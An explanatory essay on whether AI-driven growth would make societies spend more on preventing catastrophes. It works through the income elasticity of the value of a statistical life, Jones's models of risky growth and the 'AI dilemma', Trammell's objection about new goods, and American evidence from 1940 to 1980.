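# Do richer societies buy more safety? AI-driven wealth and spending on catastrophe prevention

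## The argument that richer societies buy more safety

Some economists who study long-run growth argue that safety is a luxury, meaning that people spend a larger share of their income on it as they grow richer, because additional consumption adds less to their lives and survival matters more. The claim has drawn new interest because artificial intelligence may make some societies much richer. If wealth raises the demand for safety, AI could lead those societies to prevent catastrophes they now neglect, even if nobody's priorities change.

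If AI made a country ten times richer, would it prevent more pandemics and nuclear wars, even if its leaders cared no more about them than they do today? Incomes have risen by a similar amount before. Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, estimates that average American incomes grew about sevenfold over the twentieth century. Life expectancy rose from under 50 years to 77 over the same period, but this doesn't establish that higher incomes caused the increase.

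*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the challenges that very fast AI progress would bring, argues in a single paragraph that richer societies buy more safety. According to the paper, people become much more willing to pay for longer lives as they get richer, so society invests more in reducing the risk of global catastrophe, both in absolute terms and as a percentage of wealth. The paper concludes that people will behave more cautiously if they can capture more of AI's wealth before AI becomes catastrophically dangerous. Each step in this argument could fail separately.

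### The basic terms

A luxury good is one on which people spend a larger share of their income as their income rises. Economists measure this with the income elasticity of demand, the percentage change in what people buy when their income rises by 1 percent. If a family's income doubles and it spends 50 percent more on groceries, its elasticity for groceries is below 1. If it also triples its travel budget, its elasticity for travel is above 1, so travel is a luxury.

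Because survival has no market price, economists infer one from how people trade money against small risks of death. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guidance page from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives an example. If 100,000 people would each pay an average of $100 to cut their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million for one fewer expected death. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life, or VSL. It reflects what people would pay for small reductions in risk, not what anyone would pay to escape certain death.

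Much of the argument depends on the income elasticity of the VSL. Someone who earns $50,000 and pays $100 for that small cut in risk gives up 0.2 percent of a year's income. If this person becomes ten times richer and the VSL rises in proportion to income, an elasticity of 1, the payment becomes $1,000, which is still 0.2 percent. With an elasticity of 1.5, it becomes about $3,200, or 0.63 percent. Safety is a luxury only in the second case, because the share of income spent on it rises as the person gets richer.

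A wealth effect is a change in people's choices caused only by their being richer. For example, a driver might get a raise and buy a car with better brakes as a result. The same purchase would not be a wealth effect if the driver made it because a friend's death in a crash had changed their view of the danger.

Long-term survival depends on the hazard rate, which is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) considers existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. Its main illustration sets today's hazard rate at roughly 0.1 percent a year, following a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change. If the rate stayed there, the chance of catastrophe would be about 10 percent over a century and 63 percent over a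 thousand years. Any constant rate above zero, however low, makes catastrophe certain eventually. Lasting survival requires the rate to fall toward zero fast enough that the total risk over all future time stays finite.

Preventing a pandemic is a public good because it protects everyone, including people who paid nothing, whereas better brakes protect the driver who pays for them. Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Australian government, applies this idea to the whole species in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). When one country makes a catastrophe less likely, every country benefits but only that country pays, so each government has a reason to wait for the others to pay.

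The question above also assumes that the AI faithfully does what its principals want, the principals being the governments, firms or people whose instructions it carries out. This rules out an AI that works against pandemics on its own initiative, and it leaves wealth as the only thing that changes. (An AI forecast that convinced leaders they had underrated a danger might also lead to more prevention, but through better information rather than wealth.) Faithfulness is only a limited assurance. Leigh draws on the philosopher Iason Gabriel's point that a system can be aligned with instructions, intentions, interests or values, and that these can conflict, so a machine can follow people's instructions and still harm their interests. If leaders treat a risk as smaller than it is, a faithful AI will carry out plans that contain the same mistake.

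### Four premises

Different authors state different parts of the argument. Reconstructed as a whole, it runs:

1. The value people put on survival rises faster than their income.
2. That value turns into spending and rules against rare, shared, catastrophic dangers, and not only against personal ones.
3. The resulting effort lowers risk faster than growth raises it.
4. Wealth from AI works like the growth behind the evidence, and it reaches the people who decide in time.

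Therefore neglect of catastrophes shrinks as AI makes societies richer, even though preferences stay fixed.

The argument that the value of survival rises quickly with wealth starts from diminishing returns. A person can enjoy only so much consumption in a given year. Jones asks which is worth more to someone already well off, another flat-screen television or more days of life at a high standard of living. This reasoning applies to death and does not automatically extend to losses of money. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that some economists model a catastrophe as a proportional cut in everyone's consumption. Such models contain no wealth effect, because rich and poor would give up the same fraction of consumption to avoid the cut. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* claims that richer people would pay a proportionally higher premium against catastrophic financial losses too,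 but that would require an extra assumption about preferences. The argument that safety is a luxury good therefore applies well to a disaster that kills most people but poorly to one that mainly destroys output.

Even if every citizen comes to value survival far more, each can buy a safer car, a better doctor or a house away from the flood plain, but not the prevention of nuclear war. That requires someone to pool the money or write the rules. The Australian Treasury lecture lists the obstacles: countries free-ride on one another, future people cannot vote or bargain, and a government that prevents a disaster has no visible result to point to. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model excludes these obstacles because a single planner chooses for the whole of civilization. The model can therefore show what a society would do if it acted on its values, but it gives no evidence that societies do so.

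Growth also creates dangers. Richer societies built better sanitation, stronger health systems and safer workplaces, and Leigh adds that they have become better at detecting threats from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But the same growth in knowledge led to nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and advanced AI. Safety efforts have to outpace these dangers, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a precise condition for when they can. The hazard rate must fall when a society holds consumption at its present level and spends everything that growth adds on safety. If it does, growth can fund enough safety to offset the dangers it creates. If it doesn't, catastrophe is unavoidable in their model unless consumption drops to zero, which they regard as another way of destroying civilization. Meeting this condition only makes safety feasible, and people must still choose to make the sacrifice.

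The argument's extension to AI is its least tested step. Most of what economists know about income and safety comes from growth that took decades and raised the incomes of large numbers of voters, workers and taxpayers. AI wealth might arrive within a few years and go to a small number of owners. It might also come after the dangerous period has begun, whereas the hopeful passage in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies only if the wealth comes before the catastrophic risk.

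### More money, a larger share, or enough

"Richer societies buy more safety" can mean that they spend more money on safety, spend a larger share of their income on it, or spend enough to make catastrophe unlikely. People often argue for one of these claims and conclude another.

A hypothetical country with an income of $1 trillion spends $1 billion a year, or 0.1 percent of its income, on preventing pandemics. Its income then rises to $10 trillion.

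| Income elasticity of prevention spending | Spending after the rise | Share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $3.2 billion | 0.03% |
| 1 | $10 billion | 0.10% |
| 1.5 | $32 billion | 0.32% |
| 2 | $100 billion | 1.00% |

Spending rises in every row. In the top row, the country could truthfully announce the largest pandemic budget in its history even though the share of income going to prevention had fallen by two-thirds. Safety is a luxury only in the bottom two rows. Between those rows, raising the elasticity from 1.5 to 2 triples the budget, which shows how much the exact value matters when income rises this much.

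The table doesn't show whether $32 billion, or even $100 billion, would be enough. That depends on how dangerous the richer world has become and on how much risk each dollar removes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration shows that a society can spend a rapidly growing share of its income on safety and still become less safe. In it, the hazard rate is proportional to the level of technology and to the square of the fraction of potential consumption that society allows itself. If a society's technology and potential consumption grow tenfold and it continues to give up nothing for safety, its hazard rate also grows tenfold. If it instead starts giving up a tenth of what it could consume, an enormous budget by present standards, the rate still grows about eightfold. Returning to the original rate takes a sacrifice of about 68 percent, which still leaves people consuming roughly three times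 as much as before. The 68 percent is not a forecast, because the two authors chose these exponents partly to make their graphs easy to read.

Their general result also separates spending on safety from survival in the long run. Survival depends on the curvature of utility, written γ, which measures how fast the benefit of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. Whatever the value of γ, safety is eventually a luxury, in that the planner gives up an ever-larger share of potential consumption for it. But civilization has a chance of lasting survival only if γ is greater than 1. At exactly 1, the hazard rate falls too slowly for the total risk to stay finite, and below 1 it levels off above zero, so catastrophe is certain in both cases.

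### From "richer is safer" to the growth models

The slogan "richer is safer" predates the economic research on the question. Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote against the 1970s wave of American health and safety regulation. In *Richer is Safer*, Wildavsky (1980) observed that in the century after 1870, Americans became safer from accidents and disease each time industry and wealth grew, though perhaps not at the highest levels. The *Financial Analysts Journal* carried the essay a year later, and its summary cited as the reason British data showing that people with lower incomes had higher death rates at every age (Wildavsky, 1981). Wildavsky concluded that governments that made society poorer to remove particular risks were giving up what had made people safe.

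Wildavsky's mechanism is almost the reverse of the one in the four premises. In *Wealthier Is Healthier*, an essay from the same year, he gave the example of the mechanical reaper. Its inventor, McCormick, was probably thinking about farm output and profits, but the reaper also led to better nutrition. Wildavsky argued that wealth protected people because it left them with spare resources for troubles nobody had foreseen, and he expected deliberate spending on medical care to do less good than the same money left in the economy. He offered this as an intuition and conceded that it could not be proved. A later encyclopedia entry by Aaron and Adam Wildavsky for Econlib, an online economics library, summarized the view as "A little richer is a lot safer" and named two strategies: anticipation, which tries to prevent harm, and resilience, which builds up general resources and uses them to recover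 from harm and learn from it.

The growth economists' argument depends on anticipation, the strategy that Wildavsky distrusted. A reader can accept either account and reject the other. For example, evidence that rich countries recover well from earthquakes supports Wildavsky but doesn't show that those countries will pay to prevent a nuclear war. Resilience also requires survivors who can recover and learn, and an extinction would leave none.

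Martin Katzman of Oak Ridge National Laboratory raised a different doubt in his review of Wildavsky's 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. Katzman agreed that wealth had made societies safer on average but questioned whether additional wealth would make them safer still, noting that relatively poor Utah had a much higher life expectancy than wealthier Nevada. For AI, the effect of additional wealth matters more than the average effect, because much of the new wealth may go to countries that are already rich. Wildavsky had hedged his own argument for such countries.

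Growth theory later offered a reason why richer people might deliberately choose safety. *Life and Growth* (Jones 2016) showed that under standard preferences the value of life may rise faster than consumption, so a society may do best to grow more slowly than it could. *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner 2020) applied the idea to threats to civilization and suggested that humanity may now be advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to be willing to spend sufficiently on safety. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025), a later version of the joint model, wealth raises a planner's willingness to pay for safety, and faster technological development can lower total risk partly for that reason. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which models how AI laboratories might divide computing power between safety research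 and other uses, cites Jones, Aschenbrenner and a 2026 version of the joint paper for the claim that growth raises the value of safety relative to consumption. Its main result leaves that effect out because it gives each unit of AI services the same weight however rich society becomes.

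## Why a richer society may value life more and slow risky growth

The first premise is that the value of survival rises faster than income. That value is measured by how much consumption a person would give up for another year of life. Whether that amount grows faster than consumption depends mostly on γ, the curvature of utility. If it does, a richer society may eventually have reason to turn down growth that puts survival at risk.

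### What a year of life is worth

Let u(c) be the benefit a person gets from a year lived at consumption c, and let death count as zero. Suppose the person faces a small chance p of losing the year, an expected loss of p × u(c). Paying an amount x to remove the danger costs x × u′(c), where u′(c), the marginal utility of consumption, is the benefit of one more dollar. The most the person would pay makes the two sides equal:

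x × u′(c) = p × u(c), so x/p = u(c)/u′(c)

The payment per unit of risk, u(c)/u′(c), is the value of a year of life. Dividing it by c gives its worth in years of consumption. If utility were proportional to consumption, this ratio would be exactly 1. It is normally higher because people give up their last, least useful dollars to reduce risk, while death also takes away the first, most useful ones. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, puts the American figure at about 6. A VSL of $10 million, spread over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live, comes to $250,000 a year, which is about six times consumption per person of around $40,000.

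To find out how this ratio changes with income, one needs a definite shape for u. The usual choice in growth economics is:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

The constant ū sets how good life is compared with death. It matters most when γ is above 1, because the second term is then negative, and without a positive ū nobody would prefer living to dying. Marginal utility is c^(−γ), so the ratio works out as:

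(value of a life-year) ÷ consumption = ū × c^(γ−1) + 1/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

Suppose a life-year is worth 5 years' consumption when c = 1, and consumption then rises tenfold. The starting value implies that ū is 3 for γ = 0.5, 5 for log utility (γ = 1) and 6 for γ = 2.

| γ | Benefit of a year of life | Benefit of one more unit of consumption | Life-year, in years' consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
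| 0.5 | 5 → 9.3 | 1 → 0.32 | 5 → 2.9 |
| 1 | 5 → 7.3 | 1 → 0.10 | 5 → 7.3 |
| 2 | 5 → 5.9 | 1 → 0.01 | 5 → 59 |

In the bottom row, a year of life has become only 18 percent better. The ratio rises sharply because an extra unit of consumption now brings a hundredth of the benefit it used to, so the person is more willing to give it up for more life. In the top row, extra consumption keeps much of its benefit. A life-year is worth almost six times as much as before, but consumption has risen tenfold, so the ratio falls, and it continues to fall toward 2 as consumption grows further.

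A person who paid 0.05 percent of a year's consumption to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing the year would now pay about 0.03 percent with γ = 0.5, 0.07 percent with log utility, and 0.59 percent with γ = 2.

The values in the bottom row are large because utility has a ceiling. When γ is above 1, the term c^(1−γ) shrinks toward zero as consumption grows, so u(c) can never exceed ū. With γ = 2 the ceiling is 6, and someone with a utility of 5 already has five-sixths of the most that any amount of consumption could provide in a year. Living more years is then almost the only way to become much better off. Under log utility, which has no ceiling, the value of life still rises relative to consumption, but very slowly.

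If consumption moves in step with income, the income elasticity of the value of a life-year is, by the same formula, γ + 1/ratio. At the starting point this gives 0.7, 1.2 and 2.2 for the three cases. Safety is a luxury when the elasticity is above 1, which is true only in the last two cases. As people grow very rich, the elasticity approaches 1 if γ is below 1, and γ otherwise. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner spends a growing share on safety even when γ is below 1, but that is because technology keeps adding danger. Economists also try to measure the elasticity directly, from wages and surveys.

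### Catastrophes that take consumption and spare lives

The derivation holds only for catastrophes that cause death or something as final. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) work with a catastrophe that cuts everyone's consumption by the same proportion, which produces no wealth effect.

In Martin and Pindyck's simplest example, a catastrophe will certainly halve consumption at the second of two dates unless society averts it by giving up a fixed fraction of consumption at both. With γ = 2 and no discounting, society would give up as much as a third. If consumption were ten times higher at both dates, every term in the comparison would shrink to a tenth of its size, so the answer would still be a third. The share depends partly on curvature but not on income. In their full model, where catastrophes strike at random and can recur, willingness to pay also stays a constant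 share of consumption over time.

The presence of other dangers does raise the share society would give up in this framework. If a second catastrophe of the same size also threatens and nobody averts it, society would give up 40 percent to avert the first, because the second would leave people poorer and make each remaining unit of consumption more valuable. This effect, too, requires γ above 1. People here give up more because they expect to be poorer, which works against any simple link between wealth and caution.

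In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2020) later added deaths to the model, using the VSL to value them, and found that people would pay 10 percent or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics. When a catastrophe kills people, the ratio in the table matters again, and income can change the share of consumption they would pay to avoid it.

### When research should stop

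Jones's *Life and Growth* uses the ratio to examine when a society should stop looking for new ideas. In its first model, one generation lives in each period and decides whether to do research. Research almost always raises consumption by a fixed percentage, ḡ, but with a small probability π it causes a disaster that kills the generation before it can enjoy anything. Jones calls this a "Russian roulette" theory of growth. A generation that does no research keeps the consumption it inherited and faces no danger.

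To a close approximation, research is worth doing as long as:

ḡ > [π/(1−π)] × (value of a life-year ÷ consumption)

Since ḡ and π never change, whether the inequality holds depends only on the ratio. With γ above 1, the ratio rises without limit, so at some level of wealth the inequality fails, and research and growth stop. The same happens under log utility. With γ below 1 and ū set to zero, which is how Jones handles this case, the ratio is constant. If research is worthwhile for one generation, it is worthwhile for all, and growth continues forever, although a disaster occasionally destroys a generation.

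Under the theorem, research eventually stops, but a disaster may be more likely than not to happen first, depending on society's preferences. If each round of research in the worked example offers 2 percent growth and a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster, research should stop when a life-year is worth about 20 years' consumption. With γ = 2, society reaches that point when it is about three and a half times as rich as it was at the start. This takes some 60 rounds, with about a 6 percent chance of at least one disaster. Under log utility, society must become about three million times richer, which takes roughly 750 rounds, and by then at least one disaster is more likely than not to have happened.

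In an earlier version from 2011, each generation chooses its growth rate, and faster growth causes more deaths. The outcome depends on how deaths rise with growth. If they rise in proportion to it, a society with γ above 1 ends at a fixed level of consumption. If they rise more than in proportion, so that very slow growth is nearly safe, growth still falls toward zero, but consumption keeps rising forever. Jones considers the slowdown the more robust prediction and the complete halt a fragile one. The deaths in the 2011 paper can also be treated as a single risk to everyone, in which case a society with γ below 1 keeps growing until it destroys itself, which is certain to happen eventually.

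### When research should change direction

Research also produces vaccines, airbags and pollution scrubbers. In the second model of *Life and Growth*, scientists can work on ideas that raise consumption or on ideas that save lives, and workers can make either kind of good. The two sectors have identical technology, so any difference in how many scientists and workers they get must come from what people want and from how well life-saving goods work, which the parameter β measures. A 1 percent increase in life-saving goods per person lowers the death rate by β percent.

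In the best allocation, the ratio of workers who make life-saving goods to workers who make consumption goods is proportional to the death rate multiplied by the value of a life relative to consumption. As society grows richer, the death rate falls at a speed that depends on β, leaving fewer deaths to prevent, while the relative value of each life rises at a speed that depends on γ − 1. These changes push the ratio in opposite directions, so whether it rises or falls depends on which change is faster.

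If γ is greater than 1 + β, the value of life rises faster than the death rate falls, so the planner moves scientists and workers out of the consumption sector until the share left there approaches zero. If γ is less than 1 + β, the death rate falls faster, and the planner moves them into the consumption sector instead. The shares settle between these extremes only if γ equals 1 + β.

In the range between 1 and 1 + β, people value life increasingly highly relative to consumption, but society devotes a shrinking share of its effort to saving lives because fewer deaths are left to prevent. This counts against the claim that safety is a luxury, since a rising VSL does not guarantee a rising budget share. For catastrophes, the outcome depends on whether the risk falls as ordinary mortality did. If growth keeps creating new dangers, there will still be plenty of risk to prevent.

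Consumption growth in the two-sector model runs below the feasible rate but never stops, because consumer goods kill nobody and only compete with life-saving goods for scientists. In the roulette model, discovery itself kills people, so complete safety requires ending discovery. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, also observes that growth in the two-sector model is good, but less good than safety. Total GDP growth doesn't slow in the long run, because life-saving goods count toward GDP and expand while other output lags behind.

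In the 2011 version, Jones finds that long-run consumption growth would be 33 to 79 percent of its feasible rate across a range of plausible parameters, with an average of 56 percent. For γ = 2, β = 0.25 and a middling value for the returns to research, the figure is 50 percent, so an economy able to raise consumption by 2 percent a year would choose to raise it by 1 percent.

### What evidence Jones offers

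American health data give a rough estimate of β in the condition γ > 1 + β. Between 1960 and 2007, age-adjusted death rates fell by 1.2 percent a year while real health spending rose by 4.1 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a β of about 0.29, which is probably too high because it attributes the whole decline to spending. Jones cites more careful estimates of 0.10 to 0.25. So γ has to exceed roughly 1.3 for research to move toward safety.

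Economists who study asset prices and labor supply commonly find values of γ above 1, and often above 1.5. Most evidence from how people spread their consumption over time also points to a value above 1.3, but two of the studies Jones cites imply a value below 1, which would reverse the prediction.

The direction of research seems to have changed as the model predicts for a high γ. Health accounted for about 7 percent of American research and development spending in 1960 and about 25 percent in 2007. Across eight rich countries, the share rose from 9 percent in 1991 to 16 percent in 2006. Medical equipment and pharmaceuticals made up about 4 percent of American patents in 1963 and more than 13 percent in 1999. Consumption also shifted toward health. In the 2011 version, Jones reports that health consumption per American grew by 4.67 percent a year from 1950 to 2009, while other consumption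 grew by 1.84 percent, with both adjusted for inflation using the same price index.

If the economy had already reached its long-run path, those two growth rates would mean concern for life had cut consumption growth to 40 percent of what was feasible. But about three-quarters of research still went to things other than health in 2007, which suggests the economy was far from that path. Jones infers that some of any such slowdown is still to come.

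Jones doesn't present these figures as a test of the model. Health spending includes cosmetic surgery and leaves out safer highways and fences around swimming pools. Health research may also have grown because the health sector did, for reasons unrelated to γ. Hall and Jones had earlier used the model's mechanism to explain why health takes a growing share of income. Clancy adds that the cost of complying with American health, safety and environmental regulations has risen since 1970 and that research on alternative energy has grown, but calls all of this evidence correlational.

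Most of this evidence also concerns private protection, such as the drugs that patients and their insurers buy. It supports the argument's first premise much more than the second, which is about dangers everyone shares.

### The choice between fast growth and extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* applies the same reasoning to how long a society should run an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. A journal published the paper the following year as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024).

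Suppose another year of AI raises consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of death. The average American values a year of life at 6 times annual consumption, so the risk is equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption, and the AI is worth running at first. As people grow richer, the value of a year of life rises relative to annual consumption. Once it reaches 10 times annual consumption, the risk offsets the entire gain.

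| γ | Years of running the AI | Final consumption (today = 1) | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Under log utility, the ratio rises one-for-one with the logarithm of consumption, so moving it from 6 to 10 requires a 55-fold increase in consumption. The planner accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity to get there. By comparison, American income per person has grown only about 18-fold since 1870. With γ = 2, the ratio rises almost in proportion to consumption, and a 57 percent increase is enough to end the experiment.

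If the annual risk is 2 percent, the first year's risk is equivalent to losing 12 percent of consumption. That exceeds the 10 percent gain, so the planner never turns the AI on for any value of γ in the table. Under log utility, raising the estimated risk from 1 to 2 percent therefore changes the planner's choice from running the AI for 40 years to never running it. Jones stresses that both risk figures are "completely made up," and nobody can measure such a risk to within a percentage point.

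The model's simplifications don't consistently favor either side. All the growth and risk arrive at once, so the planner can't learn from the early years. Society also can't pay to make the AI safer, an option that *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) examines separately.

In this setting, differences in wealth can lead societies with identical preferences to opposite decisions. With γ = 2 and the 1 percent risk, a society with twice the average American's consumption values a life-year at 13 years' consumption and would refuse to start the AI. A society with half the average values a life-year at 2.5 years' consumption and would run the AI for more than 11 years, accepting an extinction risk of about 11 percent. The order of events also matters, because people who were already rich would decline the gamble, while those who become rich through it turn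 cautious only after they have run much of the risk.

In an interview for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2024, *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*), Jones suggested that poorer countries might tolerate more of AI's dangers for this reason. Jones also said the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more tolerant of risk than the average person. If so, their low γ could cancel the caution their wealth would otherwise produce.

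### Infinite consumption and the ceiling on utility

The benefit of AI may be larger than 10 percent growth. In the second model in *The A.I. Dilemma*, society chooses once between continuing with ordinary growth of 2 percent a year and adopting an AI that kills everyone with some probability and otherwise makes the world much richer. In the most extreme version, consumption becomes infinite immediately.

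If γ is 1 or less, the planner accepts any risk short of certain death, since infinite consumption brings infinite utility. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature uses values above 1. The highest acceptable risk is 7.1 percent with γ = 2 and 2.6 percent with γ = 3. Growth of 10 percent a year would justify risks of 4.9 and 1.9 percent, respectively, so moving from very fast growth to infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk surprisingly little.

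The ceiling explains these numbers. When γ = 2 and a life-year is worth 6 years' consumption, a year at today's standard of living gives 6 units of benefit and the best possible year gives 7. A person who would otherwise stay at today's standard forever would accept up to a one-in-seven chance of death, about 14 percent, to reach the ceiling. But ordinary growth would move society toward the ceiling anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1 percent in Jones's calculation.

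Philip Trammell, who works with Aschenbrenner on the model of existential risk and growth, doubts that the ceiling is fixed. In his talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, he imagines the Golden Horde as a medieval society whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would find that the benefit of owning more horses levels off, and they might conclude that human welfare has an upper limit. Yet a middle-class American today seems better off than anyone could be with unlimited horses and nothing else, because new goods have raised the limit. Trammell concedes that many new products don't raise it. For example, a loaf twice the usual size gives people nothing they couldn't have had by buying two loaves.

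In Trammell's formal version, a person divides total consumption C evenly among N kinds of goods that cannot easily replace one another, and the benefit from each kind levels off as before. The value of another dollar then depends on C/N, the amount consumed of each kind. If C and N both double, that value stays the same.

Applied to the worked example, with γ = 2 and death still counted as zero, Trammell's utility function makes a life-year worth C/N − 1 years of consumption. If this ratio again starts at 5 and consumption rises tenfold, it reaches 59 with no new kinds of goods, as before, but only 29 if the number of kinds doubles. If the number of kinds also rises tenfold, the ratio stays at 5, and wealth doesn't affect the share of income people would pay for survival. They would still pay ten times as much money, because they are richer and have more to live for, but safety would no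 longer be a luxury.

The caution about infinite wealth also weakens, because doubling the range of goods doubles the ceiling. Starting from the same standard of living, a person who would have accepted a 14 percent risk to reach the old ceiling would accept a 57 percent risk to reach the new one.

The strength of this objection depends on how many new goods are truly different from old ones, and Trammell's evidence on that is indirect. People avoid financial risk as if γ were high, but they save for a richer future as if it were low. A steady arrival of new products would explain both, because it keeps future dollars useful. Habits or a wish to keep up with the neighbors could also explain both, and Trammell doesn't claim that new products are the main cause. In the abstract of a 2023 paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), Trammell concludes more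 generally that standard models overstate how far future growth will lead people to move from consumption to other goods.

In the talk, Trammell applied the conclusion to existential risk. The argument that rich people will pay for safety assumes that they run out of better uses for their money, but new products provide such uses. People who care most about humanity's long-run future might therefore want new products to arrive more slowly for a while, even though those products are a main source of long-run welfare. The objection is more pressing if AI speeds up the invention of new goods as well as the production of old ones. A tenfold rise in income that came mostly from new goods would do less for safety than the table at the start of this section suggests.

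### Longer lives and the willingness to gamble

An AI that could bring such growth might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones supposes that it cuts the annual death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The highest acceptable chance of extinction then changes as follows.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
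|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ = 2 or 3, halving mortality makes the gamble far more attractive than infinite consumption does, because the ceiling on utility limits the value of extra consumption but not of extra years. Jones describes longer life and extinction risk as being "in the same units," because both change a person's chance of being alive.

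Simple arithmetic gives most of the result. The model discounts the future by 1 percent a year for impatience, net of births, and by another 1 percent for the chance of dying. At a total of 2 percent, a stream of future years is worth 50 years today. Halving mortality lowers the total to 1.5 percent and raises the value to about 67 years. A 75 percent chance of 67 years is as good as 50 years for certain, so people would accept a 25 percent risk of extinction to halve mortality, even if consumption didn't change.

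These figures come from the 2023 version. Jones reworked the second model in April 2024, according to the revision history in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, so the journal's exact numbers may differ. But the main result still held. In May 2024, Jones told Gilson that halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 4 percent to "25% or even more."

In Jones's model, giving the future more weight makes the planner more cautious only if there are no medical gains. In that case, lowering the discount rate reduces the risk the planner accepts for infinite consumption from 7.1 to 3.1 percent with γ = 2. With medical gains, a lower discount rate raises the accepted risk to 91 percent, partly because the model holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. Jones also checks a case with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, where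 doubling lifespans still justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

These conclusions depend on the planner treating a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person faces the same risk in both cases. Jones acknowledges that many people judge the first to be worse, and anyone who does would accept less risk than the table shows.

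The gamble also makes sense only if the cures can't be had without the danger. Jones notes that it may be best to delay the AI while further work can still lower the risk. If ordinary medicine or a safer kind of AI could halve mortality by itself, the planner would have no reason to risk extinction for that benefit. The risky AI would then offer only more consumption, for which a society with γ of 2 or 3 would risk little.

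A society that had already halved mortality would also have more to lose. An extinction would destroy about 67 discounted years per person instead of 50, a third more. By Jones's formula with γ = 2, the acceptable risk for 10 percent growth would fall from 4.9 to about 4.3 percent. The drop is small because people who live longer also enjoy the extra consumption for longer. It is much larger at the lower discount rate. There, a planner would accept a 91 percent risk to gain both longer lives and infinite consumption, but only about a 0.35 percent risk for infinite consumption alone once the longer lives were secure.

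## Whether people and governments pay more for survival as incomes rise

Economists' many estimates of the income elasticity of the VSL range from about 0.1 to almost 5. The first premise holds only if the elasticity is above 1. Much of the spread arises because some studies compare one country at different dates, some compare people with different incomes at the same date, and others compare different countries.

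### How economists put a price on small risks

Most estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) come from wages. Employers have to pay more to fill dangerous jobs, so economists compare the wages of workers with similar education and experience but different risks of dying at work. If a worker on $50,000 a year earns 2 percent more, or $1,000, for each additional 1-in-10,000 annual risk of death, the implied VSL is $10 million.

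Comparing pay in dangerous and safe jobs can understate or overstate what workers demand for accepting a risk of death. People who worry least about danger take the dangerous jobs, so their pay understates what most workers would demand. But jobs with more deaths also have more injuries, and an analyst who leaves out injuries will count compensation for injury as compensation for death. In *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980*, Costa and Kahn (2003) added injury rates to their American data for 1980, and the premium for fatal risk fell by about a quarter.

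In surveys, people say what they would pay to lower their risk of dying, for example through safer roads or cleaner air. Surveys can cover countries that have no reliable wage data, but respondents don't actually pay, and small probabilities confuse people. Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, collected 1,145 survey estimates from 27 countries. In their data, stated payments were only about 50 percent higher when the risk reduction was twice as large, although someone with consistent preferences would pay nearly double.

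Neither method measures the elasticity that strictly defines a luxury. A luxury is something people buy disproportionately more of, at a given price, as they get richer, whereas the VSL is what they would pay for a small, fixed gain in safety (Hammitt, Liu and Liu 2022, *Is Survival a Luxury Good?*, in a footnote). Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, borrow an example from the economists Flores and Carson, in which a rich man may buy proportionately more bread than his poorer brother but not be willing to pay proportionately more for the same loaf.

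Spending on safety depends on which measures are available and what they cost, as well as on the VSL. Suppose a country funds every safety measure that costs less than its VSL of $10 million per life saved, and that these measures cost $1 billion a year. Its income then doubles and, with an elasticity of 0.5, its VSL rises to about $14 million. If funding the measures that cost between $10 million and $14 million per life saved takes another $2 billion a year, spending triples. Safety is then a luxury, because spending on it has grown faster than income, even though the VSL has grown more slowly. If no such measures exist, spending stays at $1 billion.

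### The same country, decades apart

The first premise is about a society growing richer, so the closest evidence comes from following one population through time. Costa and Kahn matched American census records with death rates by industry at five dates between 1940 and 1980. The VSL rose from roughly $1 million to between $4 million and $5 million in 1990 dollars. Given the growth in national output per person, this rise implies an elasticity of 1.5 or 1.7, depending on the form of the wage equation.

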